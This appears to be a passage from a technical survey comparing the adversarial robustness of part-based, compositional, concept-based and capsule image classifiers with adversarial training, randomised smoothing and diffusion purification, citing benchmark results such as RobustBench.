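A strict check on arrangement can give an attacker a new weak point. Suppose a bird has two rules, head–torso with $N=800$ and torso–wing with $N=200$. The head covers 30 cells, the torso 70 and the wing 20, all with a confidence of 1. The two values of $P_r$ are 100 and 90, so the bird's score is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 90 = 98. If an attacker turns a thin strip of the neck into background, the head no longer touches the torso and the score drops to about 18, although nearly every cell still has the right label.

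The next table shows the percentage accuracy under AutoAttack of ROCK and of the same underlying network trained to classify whole objects. The Pascal-Part pictures are divided into 10 classes and the PartImageNet pictures into 125, so the results aren't comparable with those of Sitawarin and colleagues.

| Training | Limit (brightness levels) | Pascal-Part: whole objects | Pascal-Part: ROCK | PartImageNet: whole objects | PartImageNet: ROCK |
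|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 3.9 | 23.3 | 4.8 | 9.2 |
| PGD | 8 | 25.5 | 26.8 | 10.4 | 11.8 |
| TRADES with two refinements | 8 | 25.1 | 31.7 | 9.7 | 17.3 |

With ordinary training, ROCK resists attacks much better on Pascal-Part, but only when the perturbation is tiny. Its accuracy on Pascal-Part was 5.7% at a limit of 2 levels. With adversarial training, the gain ranges from about one point to nearly eight.

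Li, Wang and colleagues also measured each component's contribution on Pascal-Part, using networks given ordinary training and attacked by PGD at a limit of 1 level. The whole-object network was 5.4% accurate under attack. Labelling the object's pixels, without parts, raised accuracy to 14.4%, and part labels raised it to 19.4%. Adding the rules about touching parts raised it to 27.5%, and weighting those rules raised it to 28.2%. In these results, the check on arrangement helps more than the part labels, though both help. In the tests by Sitawarin and colleagues, neither the labels nor the positions of the parts made a noticeable difference to robust accuracy.

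The apparent benefit of ROCK's rules may come from how they were attacked. A rule is either satisfied or not, so the rule check has no useful gradient, and PGD can't attack it directly. Li, Wang and colleagues designed five attacks to work around this. Four corrupted the part map, by aiming for random labels, the labels of another image, any wrong labels or all background. The fifth ignored the rule check and attacked the rest of the score. None targeted the narrow joins between parts. The version without rules adds up the confidence of the cells, and an attacker can differentiate that sum exactly. Accuracy under attack rose when the rules were added, but adding them also removed the exact gradient.

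The gradient-free attacks tried on ROCK were too weak to resolve this. One, which estimates the gradient from random samples, left ROCK with 52.3% accuracy on Pascal-Part at a limit of 8 levels, whereas the best of the five workarounds left it with 8.6% at only 2 levels. Two of ROCK's developers, Xiao Li and Xiaolin Hu, later co-wrote a paper warning that the non-differentiable step could have led to an overestimate of ROCK's robustness.

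### Part labels for all of ImageNet

The later paper, *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), drops the check on parts. Annotators drew 406,364 outlines of parts, covering 100 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A segmentation network trained on these outlines then labelled the parts in the remaining training images. While a ResNet-50 classifier is trained, small extra layers predict the parts from its internal features. The researchers remove these layers after training, so the finished network is an ordinary classifier that does not report or compare parts.

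The part-trained network and an ordinary ResNet-50 both had adversarial training. When perturbations were limited to 4 levels, AutoAttack left the part-trained network with 39.1% accuracy and the ordinary one with 38.1%. With 10,000 test images, each figure has a margin of error of about one point, but the part-trained network also led by 1.0 to 2.7 points under three other limits. A two-stage model that classifies from its predicted parts reached 38.7%, with more than twice as many parameters. Training with part labels thus helped a little, and making the classifier depend on the predicted parts gave no measurable further benefit.

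*Feature Averaging* (2024) supports this explanation with theory and experiments in which more detailed labels make classifiers more robust. The labels can teach the network better features even if no later step checks whether the parts agree.

### Learned parts and a model of what doesn't fit

Compositional networks, or CompNets, do compare parts with their expected positions, but they learn the parts without labels. Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Out of the Box*, tested them against patches. A CompNet takes features from the middle of VGG16, an ordinary convolutional network, and groups them into clusters that act as parts. For each class, it learns which clusters are likely at each position. A separate outlier model, trained on pictures without the objects of interest, describes features that could come from anything. In simplified form, the score of class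 $y$ is

$$\sum_i \max\big(\log p(f_i\mid y,i),\ \log p(f_i\mid\text{outlier})\big),$$

where $f_i$ is the feature at position $i$.

The outlier model limits how much a bad feature can hurt the true class. Suppose a wheel feature has a log probability of −3 under "car", and a patch changes it to a feature with −40. If the outlier model gives the new feature −5, the score for "car" drops by only 2 at that position instead of 37. In one example, the attack pasted wheel textures onto the image, and the CompNet treated them as something covering the object and ignored them.

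The next table gives the percentage of correctly classified images that each attack fooled on PASCAL3D+, an object recognition dataset. Patches covered at most 10% of the image. The texture attack chooses pieces from a prepared collection of textures, while Sparse-RS searches at random for the patch's pixels and position.

| Network | Texture attack, one patch | Texture attack, four patches | Sparse-RS, one patch |
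|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 91.6 | 95.4 | 99.6 |
| VGG16, trained on patches | 34.2 | 79.5 | 75.4 |
| CompNet | 7.8 | 24.9 | 18.0 |

Without any adversarial training, the CompNet did far better than the network trained on patches. But both attacks were black-box, so they didn't use gradients to steer the part detectors and the outlier model together. The CompNet is differentiable, so Cosgrove and colleagues could have run a white-box attack, but they reported none. The CompNet also has no certificate of robustness. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, each of the 196 features depends on an area of 100 by 100 pixels, so a central square patch covering 10% of the image can influence more than half of them.

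On German traffic signs, the plain CompNet was less useful. It classified only 61.7% of unattacked images correctly, because it confused signs that differed only in their digits. Cosgrove and colleagues raised this to 93.0% by making its parts more specific to each class and by using an ordinary network's answer when that network was confident. Sparse-RS, with patches covering at most 1% of the image, then fooled the improved CompNet on 75.8% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 79.4% for the patch-trained VGG16. Under attack, the improved CompNet therefore classified about 23% of all images correctly and VGG16 about 20%, a difference that chance could explain in a test of 1,000 images.

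CompNets use no part labels, so part labels can't explain their robustness to patches. That robustness could come from the expected positions, the outlier model or both, but Cosgrove and colleagues did not test this by removing one at a time.

### False concepts that lead to a false class

A concept bottleneck model extends the idea of named parts to any property a person can name. It first predicts concepts such as "red" or "has wings", then uses them to predict the class. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) describes attacks that erase concepts the model had detected or introduce false ones, and uses adversarial training as a defence.

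Labeling the concepts may protect better against tampering with the model than against altered images. *Birds look like cars* (2025) argues that concept bottleneck models resist a manipulation that works on networks with unlabeled reference examples, because training ties each concept more strictly to its label.

Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, studied a model in which a neural network estimates the probability of each attribute, such as a sign's colour or shape. A probabilistic circuit, which stores how attributes and classes go together, then turns these estimates into a class:

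$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_{a}\Big(\prod_{k}P(a_k\mid x)\Big)P(y\mid a).$$

The sum runs over all combinations $a$ of attribute values. Chen and Zhao proved that an attack can't change the class probabilities by more than it changes the probabilities of the attribute combinations. The circuit therefore doesn't amplify the attack, but it can't detect when the attributes are false.

Their improved model, RNPC, tolerates some wrong attributes. If any two classes differ in at least $d$ attributes, it accepts combinations with up to

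$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{d-1}{2}\right\rfloor$$

errors as belonging to the nearest class. For example, with $d=3$, a no-entry sign that the network sees as a blue circle with a slash still counts as a no-entry sign, because only the colour is wrong.

This worked well when the attack targeted few attributes. In one test, each image contained five handwritten digits, which served as its attributes. Any two classes differed in all five, so $r$ was 2. When an attack could change each pixel of one digit by up to 0.11, the original model's accuracy was below 40% and RNPC's was above 80%. RNPC's lead tended to shrink when the attack targeted more than $r$ attributes. Chen and Zhao also chose which combinations of attributes could occur, so that classes would differ in many attributes. Real classes may differ in only one or two, which would make $r$ zero.

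Their attacks maximised errors in chosen attributes rather than targeting the final class. An attacker who wanted a particular false class would push all the attributes towards that class's values. This could happen with traffic signs, because a sign's colour and shape come from the same pixels. Attacking any one attribute of a sign also made the network much worse at recognising the others, and RNPC's advantage over ordinary concept bottleneck models gradually shrank as the perturbation limit grew. Chen and Zhao reduced this effect on other attributes by training on images with one randomly chosen attribute attacked at a time, which made RNPC more robust than the ordinary models at every limit they tested.

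## How these architectures compare with standard defences

Adversarial training works on any network with computable gradients, including a capsule network. Designers can therefore combine it with agreement between parts or use it as an alternative. Checking agreement is worthwhile only if the combination outperforms an ordinary network with the same adversarial training.

### Adversarial training with and without capsules

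Gu, Wu and Tresp made this comparison with the ResNet-18 and the capsule network from their vote attack experiments. They trained both on images made with eight steps of PGD and tested them with 40 steps. The attack used to train the capsule network targeted its outputs. They trained a second capsule network on images from an attack that targeted both the outputs and the votes. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

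| Dataset and limit | Network | No attack | PGD on outputs | PGD on votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.031 | ResNet-18 | 79.45 | 43.91 | – |
| | Capsule | 75.00 | 45.49 | 43.65 |
| | Capsule, votes included in training | 76.42 | 49.62 | 44.12 |
| SVHN, 0.047 | ResNet-18 | 87.90 | 36.05 | – |
| | Capsule | 86.00 | 33.40 | 30.44 |
| | Capsule, votes included in training | 83.89 | 39.13 | 34.92 |

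An attacker can target either the outputs or the votes, so the capsule network should be judged by the lower of its two accuracies. On CIFAR-10, the capsule network and ResNet-18 are then effectively tied, because 43.65% and 43.91% differ by less than the variation between runs. On SVHN, ResNet-18 leads by 5.6 points. Without adversarial training, the capsule network had a small lead on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training removed that lead by adding about 44 points to ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD and about 39 to the capsule network's accuracy under the vote attack.

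Training also reduced the capsule network's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images by more, 17.8 points compared with 12.7 for ResNet-18. However, of the images that each network classified correctly before the attack, the capsule network still classified 58% correctly under attack, and ResNet-18 55%. A capsule network that lost less accuracy on unaltered images in training might therefore be slightly more accurate than ResNet-18 under attack.

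Including the votes in training raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 4.1 points against the attack on the outputs but by only 0.5 against the attack on the votes. The gap in accuracy between the two attacks grew from 1.8 to 5.5 points, so gradient masking may account for much of the apparent gain. On SVHN, accuracy against the vote attack rose by a more convincing 4.5 points, but the capsule network was still 1.1 points behind ResNet-18. Training on the vote attack alone did not work well. Gu, Wu and Tresp explain that this attack leaves out routing, so the network can adapt its routing to get around the perturbations.

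*RobCaps* measures the effect of adversarial training on DeepCaps by the size of the perturbation that the Carlini-Wagner attack needs. After training with PGD at a limit of 0.03, the average $L_2$ size on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.34 to 0.84, and the fooling rate fell from 100% to 96.6%. The attack fooled an undefended ResNet20 with an average size of 0.12, so the increase of 0.50 from adversarial training is more than twice the difference between the two undefended networks. It is also about four times the gain from removing dynamic routing. The effect was much smaller on traffic signs, where the average size rose from 1.16 to 1.44 and the attack still succeeded 98.6% of the time.

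It is unclear from these figures whether the capsules helped the defended network, because *RobCaps* includes no convolutional network trained the same way. The attack on CIFAR-10 was again limited to five iterations.

### What adversarial training now achieves

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a public ranking of robust image classifiers. It lists each classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack, or a lower figure if someone finds a better attack. As of May 2026, the CIFAR-10 record at a limit of 8 brightness levels was 73.71%, up from 65.87% in a copy of the leaderboard from late 2020. A very large convolutional network from 2024 held the record, with an ordinary accuracy of 93.68%. On ImageNet, where the limit is 4 levels, the record was 59.68%.

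Scores in the ranking depend heavily on training. Croce and colleagues list one convolutional design, WideResNet-28-10, many times. It scores 0.00% under attack with ordinary training and between 54.92% and 67.73% with different forms of adversarial training. Scores also rose with network size for one 2021 method that trains on generated images, from 58.50% with an 18-layer network to 63.38% with WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% with a larger version.

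That 18-layer network is closely related to the ResNet-18 that Gu, Wu and Tresp used, yet it kept 14.6 points more accuracy under a stronger attack. So the two networks that tied on CIFAR-10 were both weak by current standards. Better training might help a capsule network just as much, but the capsule network would need that improvement just to match the 18-layer network.

Attention in transformers resembles agreement between parts because it weights parts by how well they match. In two 2023 studies, adversarial training made both transformers and convolutional networks robust, and attention made little difference. Swin-L, a transformer, holds the ImageNet robustness record, but in a study that trained both kinds of network, it scored 59.56% and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-L scored 58.48%. In the other study, a convolutional network scored 56.14% and a transformer of the same size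 class scored 54.66%.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 of the ranking's CIFAR-10 models with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design. Adversarial training reduced accuracy by 7.6 points on average and by 15.8 at most. The capsule network lost more, 17.8 points. Only 41 of the comparisons match the design exactly, but their average loss is nearly the same, at 7.9 points.

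Bunzel names a different CIFAR-10 leader, a network called MeanSparse, with a robust accuracy of 75.28%. Croce and colleagues list it second, with 73.10%. The lower figure could come from a later test with a stronger attack. In both accounts, the newest models in the ranking date from 2024, so the top scores may understate what newer methods can do.

### Why the ranking has no capsule networks

Neither the model lists of Croce and colleagues nor the 2020 RobustBench leaderboard includes a capsule network or any other classifier that uses routing. The entry rules could be one reason, since they generally require a defence to have non-zero gradients, classify images without randomness and contain no optimisation loop. Croce and colleagues say that defences that break these rules often just make gradient-based attacks harder without becoming much more robust, but they make an exception for defences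 with a proof.

Many systems that check agreement break at least one rule. RANSAC, the oscillator networks and the layer vote with CrossMax have all used randomness, and ROCK's rule check has no useful gradient.

Dynamic routing is a borderline case. Hinton and colleagues thought its rounds did not minimise any sensible quantity, but *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) derives an objective function that they do minimise. On a strict reading, routing is therefore an optimisation loop. Yet the ranking includes a network with a neural differential equation, which also computes its output in many small steps, so repeated steps alone don't seem to disqualify an entry.

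The ranking's rules would not exclude every capsule network. Self-routing and the multi-scale design of Hu and colleagues are deterministic, have gradients and use no routing rounds. Developers submit models to the ranking themselves, so perhaps nobody has submitted a capsule network. Their absence is not evidence that capsule networks would score badly, but it means they lack the standard test results available for competing defences.

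### Defences that add noise

Randomised smoothing also decides by a vote, but the votes come from noisy copies of the whole image rather than its parts. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise to each, classifies them, and returns the most common class. An attacker's perturbation $\delta$ is present in every copy, so the proof of robustness relies on $\delta$ being small compared with the noise. The noisy copies of the altered image are then distributed almost like those of the original.

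Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p$ the probability that a noisy copy gets the right class, and $\Phi(z)$ the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Under the perturbation, the right class still gets at least a share of

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

of the votes. It keeps its majority while this is above one half, which holds for every perturbation smaller than

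$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

For example, with $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.977$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 2, so the certified $L_2$ radius is about 0.5. Croce and colleagues cite 2019 work of this kind by Cohen and colleagues as an example of a random defence with a real guarantee.

The certificate treats the classifier as a black box, so it would work for a capsule network. It could therefore be used for the certified comparison that Gu, Wu and Tresp proposed. Each network would first have to learn to classify noisy images, and the comparison would measure how well it does so.

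An $L_2$ certificate covers only a small part of the usual $L_\infty$ threat. On a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072 values, changing every value by 8 levels produces a perturbation of $L_2$ size 1.74. With $\sigma=0.25$, a radius that large would require $p$ to be within about two trillionths of 1, which no defender could establish by sampling. Even if the model classified 100,000 noisy copies correctly, the defender could conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is above 0.99993, which gives a radius of 0.95. More noise increases the radius but makes the images harder to classify.

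Diffusion purification defends a classifier with a diffusion model, a generative network that turns noise into a realistic image in many small steps. The defender adds enough noise to drown out the perturbation, runs the model to clean the image, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. This defence has no proof of robustness, and its measured robustness depends heavily on the attack. The attacker's gradient has to pass back through every cleaning step, and it varies between runs because the noise is random. Attackers who computed the full gradient and averaged it over many draws found considerably less robustness than early tests had suggested.

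Diffusion models have improved robustness more dependably when used to generate extra images for adversarial training. A network trained this way leads the $L_2$ ranking of Croce and colleagues, with 84.97% robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.5. It classifies images deterministically, so AutoAttack can test it without the problems that purification causes.

### Which results can be compared

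The next table compares results for several defences. The first two rows come from Gu, Wu and Tresp, and the other adversarial training rows come from the lists of Croce and colleagues. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Defence | Data | Limit | Attack or proof | No attack | Robust or certified | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 0.031 | PGD, 40 steps | 79.5 | 43.9 | 2021 |
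| Capsule network, adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 0.031 | PGD on votes, 40 steps | 75.0 | 43.7 | 2021 |
| 18-layer network, adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 87.4 | 58.5 | 2021 |
| WideResNet-94-16, adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 93.7 | 73.7 | 2024 |
| Oscillator network, $N=2$ | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | AutoAttack, averaged gradients | 84.6 | 64.9 | 2024 |
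| Layer vote with CrossMax | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | Adaptive attack | 88.9 | 10.9 | 2024 |
| WideResNet-70-16, adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 0.5 | AutoAttack | 95.5 | 85.0 | 2023 |
| Vote over image bands | CIFAR-10 | 5 by 5 patch | Proof | 83.8 | 57.6 | 2020 |
| Swin-L, adversarial training | ImageNet | $L_\infty$, 4/255 | AutoAttack | 78.6 | 59.7 | 2023 |

Only the first two rows isolate the effect of capsules, because those networks had similar layers and the same kind of training. The 18-layer network and WideResNet-94-16 can be ranked against each other, since both were tested with the same attack and limit.

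Comparing the first two rows with those two is rougher, because AutoAttack is a harder test than PGD. The limits are practically the same, as 0.031 is 7.9 brightness levels. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained with one fast form of adversarial training had 51.3% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack. The difference may not be the same for other networks, but it suggests that the capsule network is behind the 18-layer network by more than the 14.8 points between their scores of 43.7% and 58.5%.

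The oscillator network's 64.9% looks competitive, but it is less reliable than the figures for deterministic networks until someone independently tests the network with an adaptive attack. CrossMax would also have ranked above the 18-layer network if judged by AutoAttack alone.

The last three rows can't be ranked against the others or against each other. An $L_2$ limit of 0.5 is a much weaker threat than an $L_\infty$ limit of 8 levels, a patch is a different kind of threat, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. The figure for the vote over image bands is also certified, not measured.

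*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites objections that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. But the study reached the same conclusions with AutoAttack as with its own mixture of FGSM and PGD for nearly all the training methods and architectures.

### Computing cost

Routing slows attacks, but not enough to be a useful defence. Gu, Wu and Tresp timed their attacks on CIFAR-10 with a single Nvidia V100 graphics processor. The capsule network took 5.65 milliseconds to classify an image. Creating one adversarial image with PGD took 471.81 milliseconds when attacking the outputs and 414.58 milliseconds when attacking the votes. Even at the slower speed, an attacker could process all 10,000 test images in about 79 minutes.

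Leaving out routing cut attack time by 12% for PGD and 51% for DeepFool, but attacks on the votes still took longer than attacks on ResNet-18. Gu, Wu and Tresp attribute this to software that handles convolutions more efficiently than voting.

The defender has to do more of the computation. Adversarial training with eight steps of PGD needs about eight extra forward and backward passes for each weight update, and in a capsule network every pass includes routing. Randomised smoothing moves the extra computation from training to use. Classifying 100,000 noisy copies at 5.65 milliseconds each would take more than nine minutes for one image, though processing the copies in large batches would shorten this.

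### From small images to photographs

Capsule researchers have mostly tested robustness on very small images. Hu and colleagues evaluated their 2025 network on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, the same four datasets Michels and colleagues used in 2019. *RobCaps* enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64 pixels across, which adds no detail. It also left the 2017 design out of its CIFAR-10 attacks because that network classified only 77.3% of unaltered images correctly. Sabour acknowledges that earlier capsule networks struggled with complex images that have backgrounds and texture.

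The 2017 design grows quickly with image size. On a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, its two convolutional layers would produce a 104 by 104 grid of positions, and so about 346,000 primary capsules. With 1,000 classes, these capsules would produce 346 million votes, and the matrices that compute the votes would contain 44 billion learned weights, compared with 1.5 million for handwritten digits.

Later designs avoid most of this growth. Hu and colleagues average the features within each patch before forming a capsule, which leaves 84 primary capsules, compared with 1,152 in the 2017 network. The same scheme would produce about 4,100 on an image seven times as wide and seven times as high. The computation required therefore doesn't by itself rule out a test on ImageNet.

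Such a test would be informative because results on small images do not reliably predict results on larger ones. DeepCaps was far less robust than ResNet20 on handwritten digits but more robust on CIFAR-10. Attacks on ImageNet can also make much larger total changes to an image. Changing each of the 150,528 values in a photograph by 4 levels produces a perturbation of $L_2$ size 6.1, which is 3.5 times what 8 levels allow on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training has made both convolutional networks and transformers usefully robust under those conditions, but capsule networks have no comparable result.
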